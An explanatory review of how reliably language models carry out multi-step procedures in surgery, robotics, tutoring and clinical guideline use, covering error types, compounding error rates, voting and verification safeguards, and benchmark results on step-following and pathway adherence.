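# How reliably language models follow procedures in medicine, robotics and education, and the safeguards proposed

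## What a procedure demands, and how it can go wrong

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next words in a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The same program can draft a treatment plan, write commands for a robot or comment on a student's algebra.

Much of this work consists of procedures, which are sets of steps whose completeness, order and conditions decide whether the result is right or safe. Surgeons performing a gastric bypass, for example, join the small bowel to a pouch made from the stomach and then test the join for leaks. The test has four required steps: place a tube in the stomach, clamp the bowel, inject dye, and look for dye escaping. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote out the rules of this test with two experienced bypass surgeons.

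A precondition is something that must be true before a step can happen. For example, the surgeon cannot inject dye until the tube is in place. The clamp does not have to be closed for dye to flow, but if it is open, the dye runs off downstream and the test reveals nothing about the join. The dye step therefore depends on the clamp step, and this dependency fixes their order. Some other steps have no fixed order. In the same operation, the surgeon may divide the omentum, a fold of fatty tissue, before making the stomach pouch. Procedures also have branches, which are steps that apply only in some cases. If there is bleeding during the leak test, the surgeon stops the bleeding, though under these rules only once clamping has begun. The state is how things stand at a given moment, such as clamp closed and dye not yet in. State tracking means keeping a correct record of the state and of what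 has happened as the steps proceed, which is needed to tell whether a precondition holds.

Li and colleagues distinguish completing a task from following its protocol. Surgeons are supposed to confirm certain anatomical landmarks before cutting the duct of the gallbladder, but studies have found that many finish the operation without doing so. For clinical decisions, the corresponding measure is guideline adherence, which is how closely a decision, or the process of reaching it, matches a clinical guideline. A good outcome is weak evidence of adherence because skipping a safety step usually causes no immediate harm.

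### Why the steps matter

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO), which eight hospitals in eight countries introduced between October 2007 and September 2008. Surgical teams confirm its items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

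The same study tracked six of the safety steps individually. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and for only 56.7% afterward. One hospital never completed all six for any patient in either period, yet its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Among other changes at that hospital, the share of patients who were properly given an antibiotic within 60 minutes before the incision rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The study cannot isolate a cause, but the pattern suggests that some steps matter much more than others, and that a count of completed steps can hide whether the most important one was done.

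*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) was a much larger study. It used the natural experiment created when Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on checklist use, and it covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the one in 2009.

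Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the work. The province required no team training, and its hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more, whereas in a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist, although healthier patients may have been more likely to get one. Alternatively, the hospitals in the 2009 study may have improved because they knew that researchers were watching. Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, and neither assigned it at random, so they can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the Ontario result is stronger evidence against adopting the checklist as a policy than against the steps on it. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which proper use of antibiotics, by itself,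 cut wound infections by 33 to 88%. Like an Ontario hospital that had just adopted the checklist, a language model that can recite a guideline will not necessarily carry out the steps.

In teaching, the procedure is the student's own working. An answer-based tutoring program lets the student work on paper, type in a final answer and learn whether it is right. A step-based program has the student enter each line of working and responds to it. *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011; ITS are intelligent tutoring systems) presented the pooled results of a review of experiments on both kinds of program. Compared with no tutoring, step-based programs raised test scores by 0.76 standard deviations and answer-based ones by 0.31. VanLehn's explanation is that a student who is told which line is wrong has much less reasoning to search for the mistake than one who is told only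 that the final answer is wrong.

The comparison between 0.76 and 0.31 is indirect because the two figures come from different experiments. The review had only two head-to-head comparisons, in which step-based tutoring had an average advantage of 0.40. *A Step-Based Tutoring System to Teach Underachieving Students* (VanLehn, Milner and colleagues, 2023) later found an advantage of 0.84 among university students learning to turn word problems into equations, though the step-based program was the team's own. Programs that discussed the reasoning inside each step did not reliably beat step-based ones in any of 11 comparisons, and human tutors, at 0.79, did about as well as the step-based programs. The step therefore seems to be the useful unit for tutoring, which means that a tutor, human or machine, has to judge each step correctly and find the first one that went wrong.

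Unlike edits to text, some of a robot's physical actions cannot be undone. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, point out that the outputs of these systems move hardware and can injure people. They define procedural safety to include task order, preconditions, constraints and "recoverable states", meaning that it should be possible to recover from a mistake at every point in the task. Software agents commonly try something, read the error message and try again. This is harmless when a failed attempt changes nothing, but a robot arm that has poured, cut or crushed something has changed the situation for every later attempt, sometimes permanently.

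### Kinds of error, and when they show

Five kinds of error recur in procedural work. The examples in the table come from the leak test and the surgical checklist.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A required step is missing | The team closes the wound without counting the sponges |
| Order error | All required steps are present, but in a sequence that breaks a dependency | The dye goes in before the clamp is closed |
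| Wrong branch | The steps belong to a different case from the one at hand | The team expects heavy blood loss but prepares for a minor operation |
| Lost state | The record no longer matches the facts | The sponge tally is wrong, and one stays in the patient |
| Acting too early | The step comes in its proper place in the sequence, but before its moment | The patient gets the antibiotic on the ward and then waits three hours for surgery |

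These kinds of error overlap somewhat. Lost state, in particular, tends to cause the others. For example, someone who has forgotten that the clamp is open will inject the dye at the wrong time, and an observer who sees only the finished list of actions will record an order error.

Errors also differ in when they come to light. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) takes the term "latent failure" from safety engineering and applies it to cooking. An immediate failure blocks the step, so somebody notices it at once. A cook without a knife cannot chop lettuce, and picks one up. A latent failure blocks nothing at the time and shows its effect only later. If the cook forgets the salt, the soup still simmers, and somebody adds salt at the table. An irreversible failure is a latent failure that no later step can repair. If a cook cuts raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same unwashed board,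 the salad is contaminated, and washing the board afterwards does not help.

All three of these kitchen mishaps begin with a skipped step (picking up the knife, adding the salt, washing the board), so the type of error alone does not determine how bad it is. Timing also matters. A baker who forgets the baking powder can stir it in until the cake goes into the oven, but after that the mistake is permanent. A check on a procedure has a similar deadline for each step, and a correct warning that arrives later is of little use.

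Many planning systems for robots and software agents execute a plan until something fails, then plan again. Lu and colleagues note that this loop handles immediate failures but misses latent ones, which are common in the plans that language models write for kitchen robots.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a procedure has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single failed step spoils the whole. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

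P(whole procedure succeeds) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*

If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it will complete a 14-step procedure without error 87% of the time (0.99^14 ≈ 0.87) and a 95-step procedure 38% of the time (0.99^95 ≈ 0.38).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which gives *n* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the step accuracy. With *s* at 50%, a step accuracy of 99% yields about 69 steps and a step accuracy of 99.9% about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single questions, even though the second can complete about ten times as many steps at the same success rate.

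Sinha and colleagues note that this arithmetic assumes independent steps, a constant *p*, and a model that never corrects itself. In their own experiments, *p* changed as the task went on. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this first test, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

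To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when they planted errors in the record, and the more they planted, the more it fell. They hypothesize, plausibly, that training teaches a model to continue its context, so a model that sees many mistakes makes more. The planted errors had little effect on "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer. In 2025, GPT-5 in its thinking mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

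When a single mistake ruins the procedure, only the effect of length lowers the chance of success, because the procedure has already failed by the time the model reacts to its own errors. When mistakes can be repaired, the model's reaction to its past errors is more worrying than the effect of length, because it occurs when the model needs to recover.

Larger tests have found departures from the formula in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covered ten models and 23,392 task attempts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts roughly 33% for tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. The study concludes that reliability decays faster than the formula implies. Its averages support that conclusion less well, because the success rate across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the formula applied to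 the average predicts about a third.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. On chains of 20, models passed 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the individual subtasks would predict. Part of the reason may be that the chains were effectively shorter than 20 steps, since few subtasks actually depended on earlier ones and a typical successful run needed only 14 calls. Failures may also have been concentrated in a few cases. If a model got every step wrong for the 1% of patients who are most unusual, and every step right for everyone else, each step would have a success rate of 99%, and so would the whole procedure, whether it had 14 steps or 95.

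*p*^*n* is a baseline for judging a result, but a poor substitute for running the whole procedure and counting how often it succeeds.

### Three safeguards, and what a check leaves behind

Most proposals for using a language model in a risky procedure put some safeguard between its output and the patient, the robot or the student. The most direct is a verification module, or verifier, a separate component that checks an output before anyone uses it. A verifier may be formal software. A short program can confirm that a surgical plan puts the clamp before the dye, and it will do so the same way every time, but it checks only the rules that somebody wrote into it. A verifier may also be a second language model, which can judge things no one has written a rule for but can itself be wrong. Verifiers need testing too. Wan and colleagues required each of their automatic graders to reject an empty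 attempt, accept a correct solution, and reject a correct solution whose evidence had been deliberately corrupted. The last test exposes a grader that would approve nearly anything. A reviewer who then tried to fool the finished graders still found six ways to do it.

A human-in-the-loop check puts a person in that position, who reviews or approves the model's output before it takes effect, or advises on cases the model flags as uncertain. People bring knowledge of the situation that wasn't in the model's input, and they can take responsibility for the decision. They are also slow and expensive, they get tired, and they tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias). The Ontario hospitals are a warning here as well, because a report that a check took place doesn't prove that anyone looked.

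Counterfactual simulation means working out what would happen if a step were taken, before taking it. It requires a description of each action's preconditions and effects. In the kitchen model that Lu and colleagues built, the action "grab" requires that the agent's hands are empty and that the object can be picked up, and its effect is that the agent holds the object. A program, or the language model itself in writing, can go through a plan, update the state after every step and stop where something goes wrong. In principle this catches latent failures, such as a contaminated salad, before the plan is carried out. But it depends entirely on the list of effects, so if nobody recorded that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board, the simulation will pass the plan.

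A check's recall is the share of real errors it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. If a model gets 7% of its outputs wrong, 70 of every 1,000 outputs contain errors. A check with 90% recall catches 63 of them and misses 7. If someone corrects every error it catches, the remaining error rate is 0.07 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.007, or 0.7%.

That calculation holds only if the check is equally likely to catch any error the model makes. Li and colleagues found large differences by type of error when they gave language models 191 valid and 199 rule-breaking sequences of surgical steps and asked which were acceptable, without showing the models the full rules. GPT-5.2 caught 97.1% of the sequences whose only fault was a step that did not belong, but only 18.3% of those whose only fault was the order. In the leak test, ChatGPT approved a plan that put the dye before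 the clamp, giving as its reason that all the required steps were there. If the 70 errors in the example above were all order errors, a checker that caught 18.3% of them would let about 57 through, and the error rate would drop from 7% to only 5.7%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in the same test, caught 80.3% of the order errors but also rejected 38.2% of the valid plans. If 70 of 1,000 outputs had order errors, that would mean about 56 correct alarms and 355 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, and a busy clinician would soon stop reading them. Newer models exist, and a checker that has the full rules should do better. But adding checkers would not solve the problem, because they may miss the same errors. Two checkers that each catch 90% of errors would reduce a 7% error rate to 0.07% if their misses were independent, but only to 0.7% if they missed the same errors.

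## A controlled test of carrying out written steps

When a language model gets a treatment plan wrong, the cause is often unclear. It may lack knowledge of the guideline, misread the case, or make a mistake partway through the correct steps. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested only the last kind of failure. They gave 15 models arithmetic procedures written out in full and asked for the final value, so the models didn't have to plan or recall facts.

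### The procedures

One of the shortest procedures has five steps. With the inputs x = 8 and y = 7, it runs as follows:

| Step | Instruction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = x, S2 = y | 8 and 7 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The models saw the instructions and the inputs, and had to work out the values themselves. The answer is S7, which is 8.

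Look-back is the number of recent results that a step can use. At look-back 1, each step combines the latest result with y, so the model carries only one result forward. The example has look-back 2, and its last step uses S5, the result before S6. At look-back 7, the highest setting, the model has to distinguish seven recent results and pick the right ones, so the task tests state tracking as well as arithmetic.

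The full test has 55,000 procedures, each 5 to 95 steps long. Some use only one operation, and others mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division at random. All 15 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They range from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to Kimi-K2.5, with about 1.1 trillion. None had a calculator or could run code. A program computed the correct value of every step, and the main score counted only the first answer that a model marked as final.

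### What went wrong as the procedures grew

| Measure | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps done correctly before the first error | 89% | 28% |
| State-tracking errors, as a share of first errors | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| No readable answer, as a share of wrong answers | 28.8% | 43.1% |

The figures on individual steps come from the ten models that showed their working in at least half of their outputs. Panda and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model applied the right operation to the values it had already written, so an early mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong.

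Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. In state-tracking errors, the model used the wrong earlier value, swapped the two numbers in a subtraction or skipped a step. In procedures with mixed operations, the accuracy of these ten models also fell from 32.4% at look-back 1 to 22.1% at look-back 7, with most of the drop occurring by look-back 4.

For seven of the models, between 12% and 20% of examples had a right answer despite a wrong step. In the example above, for instance, no later step uses S6, so a model could get S6 wrong and still return 8. A grader who sees only final answers would pass that work and would not learn what happens when a later step does need S6.

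Counting the visible steps is not much better. Among outputs that showed the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step right, and some restated the instructions without computing anything. Models also rarely corrected themselves. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in a model's output, instead of only as its first answer, raised average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

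Anyone waiting for the number will notice right away if it is missing. If the shares in the table hold for all 15 models, about 11% of outputs had no readable answer at 5 steps and about 34% at 95. Among outputs with an answer, accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 30%. Formatting accounts for part of the decline, but nearly half of all outputs at 95 steps contained a wrong number that looked like any other answer.

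### Why a single error rate does not fit

Under the formula *p*^*n*, 63% accuracy over 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91% (0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.91), while 20% over 95 steps implies about 98% (0.20^(1/95) ≈ 0.98). If step accuracy stayed at 91%, models would correctly complete fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the 95-step procedures. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that models make fewer mistakes per step when the procedure is longer.

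The results for individual steps don't support that reading. If every step succeeded 96% of the time, the share of steps completed before the first error would average 89% in a 5-step procedure and 25% in a 95-step one. The observed shares were 89% and 28%. A nearly constant success rate fits the steps reasonably well, so most of what remains unexplained is how the steps turn into final answers.

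Averaging over very different models explains much of it. Suppose that one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 50%. On average, they would finish 49% of 5-step procedures and 19% of 95-step ones. The formula would turn those averages into step accuracies of 87% and 98%, even though each model's step accuracy is the same at both lengths. The tested models differed just as widely, with gpt-oss-120b answering 60% of all the procedures correctly and Mistral-7B-Instruct 1.5%. The weak models pull down the average for short procedures, and almost all the successes on long ones come from the strong models.

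Formatting failures distort scores on short procedures most, because a model that misunderstands how to present its answer fails the whole example, however few steps it has. The instructions made such misunderstandings more likely because they required all intermediate steps and also nothing except the marked answer. On the procedure shown above, Olmo-3-7B-Think returned 42, the sample answer in the instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct opened with 12, worked through the steps to reach 8, and then repeated 12.

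Errors also depend on the procedure. When the only operation is addition and the look-back is 1, every step adds y again, so the result after *n* steps is x + *n*y. A model that uses this formula needs only one multiplication, whether the procedure has 5 steps or 95. Other procedures are too hard for a model without a calculator. A few families of easy procedures can keep average accuracy at 95 steps well above what it would be if errors at each step were independent.

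### Large numbers, stronger models and tools

Multiplication and division are a weak part of the test. Repeated multiplication produced correct answers as large as 10^190, and the grader compared answers to three decimal places whatever their size. Average accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some of the answers recorded as arithmetic errors were only approximations. When Panda and colleagues loosened the tolerance from 0.1% to 1%, the share of steps that Magistral-Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%.

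Large numbers explain only part of the decline. Among procedures in which every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 59.6% for those with 5–15 steps to 33.6% for those with 85–95. This is the study's best evidence that length itself reduces accuracy. It may understate the effect, since long procedures whose values stay small probably include many of the easy repeated additions.

The study covers no commercial frontier models, and stronger models had already done far better on a similar task. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models their running-total task as one long list and measured how many steps each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so a model can add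 them in convenient groups. The arithmetic procedures with high look-back allow much less of this, so GPT-5's result does not show how it would do on them.

Nobody needs a language model for these procedures, because a few lines of code run them perfectly. The results matter for work where a program can do only some of the steps and the model has to keep track of the rest. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, built such a case from MD5, a method for turning a message into a short digital fingerprint. Exact tools did all the arithmetic, but the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to call them 196 times and carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

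Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct. The formula predicts 14% at 99% accuracy per step, so this is a success for a model that an ordinary company can run on its own machines. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted. The tools caused none of the failures in completed runs. Most often, the model had put the four numbers back in the wrong order. A calculator removes a model's arithmetic slips, but the model still has to track the state itself.

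### Results from the newest models

In tests from late 2026, models were much more accurate on single steps but still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, all released since late July 2026, answer 544 elementary questions without tools. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Each question came in four versions, and when a model had to answer every version correctly four times, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

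Those scores are lower, but still higher than they would be if errors were independent. A model with 97% accuracy would then get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time. The errors must be concentrated in a few questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly. The test is limited as evidence about procedures because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and because 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in a picture.

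Small differences per stage still add up on longer work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) tests models on multi-stage jobs on a computer's command line. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the stages it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, passed an average of 74% and completed all six in 16% of runs. The study defines its average so that the sixth power gives the final figure, so the match with *p*^*n* is not evidence that the stages are independent.

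In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), frontier models did well on the simpler kinds of state-tracking problem but fell to the level of guessing on the harder kinds once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pretrained models also did much worse on the same sequence of updates when it appeared as changes to named spreadsheet cells.

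Putting steps in order is a separate skill from carrying them out, and it also gets harder as procedures get longer. *StepBench* (2026), which uses real-world procedures, gave GPT-5.6 Sol all the required steps and asked it to arrange them. The model reproduced the reference order in 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of its other orders may also have been valid, since some steps don't depend on each other. Longer procedures did not always make an incorrect step harder to spot. Gemini 3 Flash improved at this from 68.5% with four steps to 80.3% with nine or more, perhaps because a longer procedure gives more context for noticing the error.

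### One step at a time, with a vote

If errors are rare and random, repeating each step and comparing the answers should remove nearly all of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

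Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. It gives the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, with no other history, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other answer.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call of the model, which does the next move.

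If a single response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970,000, but the chance of a perfect million-step run is still 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only a little more than ten times as much.

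Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even in 2025, whose error rate on this puzzle was around 1 in 1,000. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the model made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They had checked beforehand that its mistakes were close to independent. When they ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step failed both times. Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped keep the mistakes independent, because these responses tended to be wrong on the same steps.

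Under the formula, extra votes help only while *p* is above one half. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places along a line. Using one call per move and a vote, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. The puzzle with 15 a side takes only 255 moves, but GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few of them.

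Voting happens to suit the Towers of Hanoi, where Pushkin and Abbé found that errors were spread thinly over the moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise attributes failures on a version of the puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors. It may be impossible to tell by inspecting another task whether its errors are spread this way. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 could not work out whether the string 11000 contains an even number of ones, a step that would have seemed safe.

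Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model plays out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on those longer sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a little later, and the model can then reconsider. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved all its 15-piece runs. The system looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it misses any mistake that every response shares. Different models tended to fail on different moves, which suggests that a vote among several models would catch more mistakes.

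Some of MAKER's success probably comes from restating the position at every step, separately from any benefit of voting. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested such reminders on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its thinking mode off. The model had to number 400 records. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Serval also planted an error of 10 in the count. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs without reminders, but recovered within two steps every time when Serval restated the correct count before each record.

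The reminder has to come from something that tracks the true state, such as a program that logs each completed step. Repeating the rules to the model could not replace it. In the eight runs where Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model soon began to make mistakes in a different part of the task, which was to recognise records it had already seen.

Besides a reliable log, voting requires someone to divide the work into steps small enough for the model to get right more often than not, and a system that can recognise when two answers agree. Recognising agreement is easy in the Towers of Hanoi, where two correct moves match character for character, but harder in medicine, where two sound treatment plans may have hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether answers are equivalent, in which case the vote would be only as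 reliable as that model's judgement.

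## Following clinical guidelines

In *Evaluation and Mitigation of the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested whether language models' decisions agreed with authoritative clinical guidelines. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, summarizing the study in *Answer Engineering* (2026), write that the models often failed to follow diagnostic and treatment guidelines and could be confident in recommendations that departed from them.

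### Turning guidelines into cases

Most medical tests of language models score only the final answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, also scored the steps that led to it. Their test, MEGA-CDP (August 2026), draws on 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines from 2020 to 2025. They built it in three stages:

1. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree. Each fork is a yes-or-no question about one finding in the patient, such as whether a blood value is above a threshold, and each branch ends in a conclusion.
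2. Chen and colleagues listed every route from the first question to a conclusion, which gave 42,353 clinical decision pathways (the "CDP" in the name). The median pathway has six questions and the longest has 62.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote a short patient story for each pathway. The story contains every fact that the pathway needs but does not reveal the questions.

Models and human reviewers checked a sample of the results from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the stories.

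The model receives the whole guideline and one patient story, then writes down its steps in order and its decision. Because the guideline contains everything needed to decide the case, a wrong decision usually means the model misapplied the text rather than lacked medical knowledge.

### Measuring the distance from a pathway

Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, scores how well each step the tested model wrote matches each step of the guideline's pathway. A line-by-line comparison wouldn't work because the tested model may word a step differently, leave one out or add one. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a distance, which is 0 for a full match and 1 for two steps with nothing in common.

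Chen and colleagues then line up the lists with dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences of different lengths. The alignment starts by pairing the first steps of both lists and ends by pairing the last ones. In between, it moves forward one place in either list or in both, and never goes back, so a step can have more than one partner. Of all the alignments that these rules allow, the method picks the one with the smallest total distance. The pathway consistency cost is the average distance over its *K* pairs:

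cost = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_K) / *K*

Suppose the guideline's pathway is A, B, C and the model wrote A, C. The two A's pair at distance 0, and so do the two C's. B has no match, so it must pair with the model's A or C, at distance 1. The total distance is 1 over three pairs, so the cost is 1/3.

If the model adds an irrelevant step X and writes A, X, B, C, the penalty is 1/4. Writing A twice adds no penalty. Swapping the last two steps gives a penalty of 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which of several equally short alignments the program picks. The penalty also weights all steps equally, so forgetting to ask about a mild symptom counts as much as forgetting to ask about a drug allergy.

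### Right decisions by a different route

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 of the cases. The table shows results for three of the models, first when the story included all the facts and then in a harder version where the model had to ask for them. A lower cost is better.

| Model | Cost, facts given | Correct decisions, facts given | Cost, model asks | Correct decisions, model asks |
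|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |

When the story gave all the facts, three of the 16 models ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and on how closely they followed the guidelines' pathways. GPT-5.4 stayed closest to the pathways but came 11th in accuracy. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, was the most accurate but came ninth in following the pathways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second on both measures.

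Both kinds of mismatch can occur with decision trees. A model that answers every question correctly except the last scores well but may still choose the wrong treatment. Another model may recognise the case and skip straight to the right treatment, much as some models in the arithmetic test reached the right number despite a wrong step. This shortcut can harm a patient if a skipped question would have changed the decision.

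There is some reason to doubt GPT-5.4's lead, because OpenAI models also wrote the pathways and scored the steps. The choice of judge doesn't explain the lead, since GPT-5.4 also came first when Qwen3-8B was the judge and when Chen and colleagues used a simpler measure of text similarity. But GPT-5.4 may break problems into steps the same way GPT-5.2 does, and the study does not rule this out.

Two of the Qwen models each have a version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The reasoning versions were at least as accurate but had much higher costs (50% against 34% for one model, and 51% against 37% for the other). They may have left some steps of their reasoning out of the pathway they wrote down, in which case a clinician reviewing the pathway would not see those steps. Extra medical training gave no consistent advantage. Baichuan-M3-235B, a version of Qwen3-235B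 trained further on medicine, was nine points less accurate than the original when it had all the facts.

### When the model has to ask

In the harder version, the model still has the guideline but must ask a simulated patient one question per turn until it reaches a decision. The sequence of its questions counts as its pathway.

Average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 65.4% to 24.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 45.4%. Unfinished conversations account for part of the fall. GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of its conversations in the required format, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, completed 24.1%. Even if all of GPT-5.4's correct decisions came from conversations it finished, it was right in only about 32% of those. Claude finished 99.2%, so its 30-point drop must come almost entirely from what it asked and how it used the answers. In one conversation, Claude reached the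 right decision after leaving out some of the guideline's questions, adding unnecessary ones and asking others in reverse order.

Which model asks the best questions depends on how much an unnecessary question matters. Chen and colleagues also measured what share of the guideline's steps a model covered in the right order, ignoring anything extra. Baichuan-M3-235B scored highest, at 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for Claude and 31.9% for GPT-5.4, but it came only 11th on pathway cost, which penalises extra questions. Extra questions could waste time in an urgent case, but in most consultations a missed question is the more serious fault.

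### Plans with steps in an unsafe order

Pathway cost compares a model's steps with a single reference sequence, even though some checks can come in either order. It often makes no difference, for instance, whether a doctor asks about pregnancy or drug allergies first. Li and colleagues used explicit rules to class their surgical plans as valid or invalid, and showed that such comparisons can badly misjudge them. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one list into another, accepted only 18.8% of the valid plans. A measure of relative order accepted 93.2% of them but caught only 11.3% of the plans with order errors.

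They did not test dynamic time warping, which penalises repeated steps less but also depends on one reference. Chen and colleagues did compare it with human judgement on 200 pairs of pathways, and the cost agreed with the annotators 90% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. However, the annotators were choosing the pathway closer to the reference, which isn't necessarily the safer one.

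Language models that judged the surgical plans directly were usually better at recognising valid variations, but most failed to detect unsafe step orders. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 99.5% of the valid plans, but also 88.7% of those whose only fault was the order of the steps. Hulu-Med-32B, a medical model, accepted 91.5% of these misordered plans. As in the leak test, the judges seemed to check whether the right steps were present and give too little weight to their order. They had descriptions of the steps and the phase of the operation each belonged to, but not the ordering rules.

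Writing a plan was also hard. Li and colleagues gave ten open models video clips of gastric bypass operations and asked them to plan the remaining steps of the current phase. They counted a plan as correct only if it broke none of their rules. Lingshu-32B, another medical model, had the following results:

| What Lingshu-32B received | Plans that obeyed every rule |
|---|---|
| Video, current phase and list of completed steps | 31.1% |
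| The same, plus the name of the current step | 51.1% |
| The same, plus a list of the steps in each phase | 71.1% |

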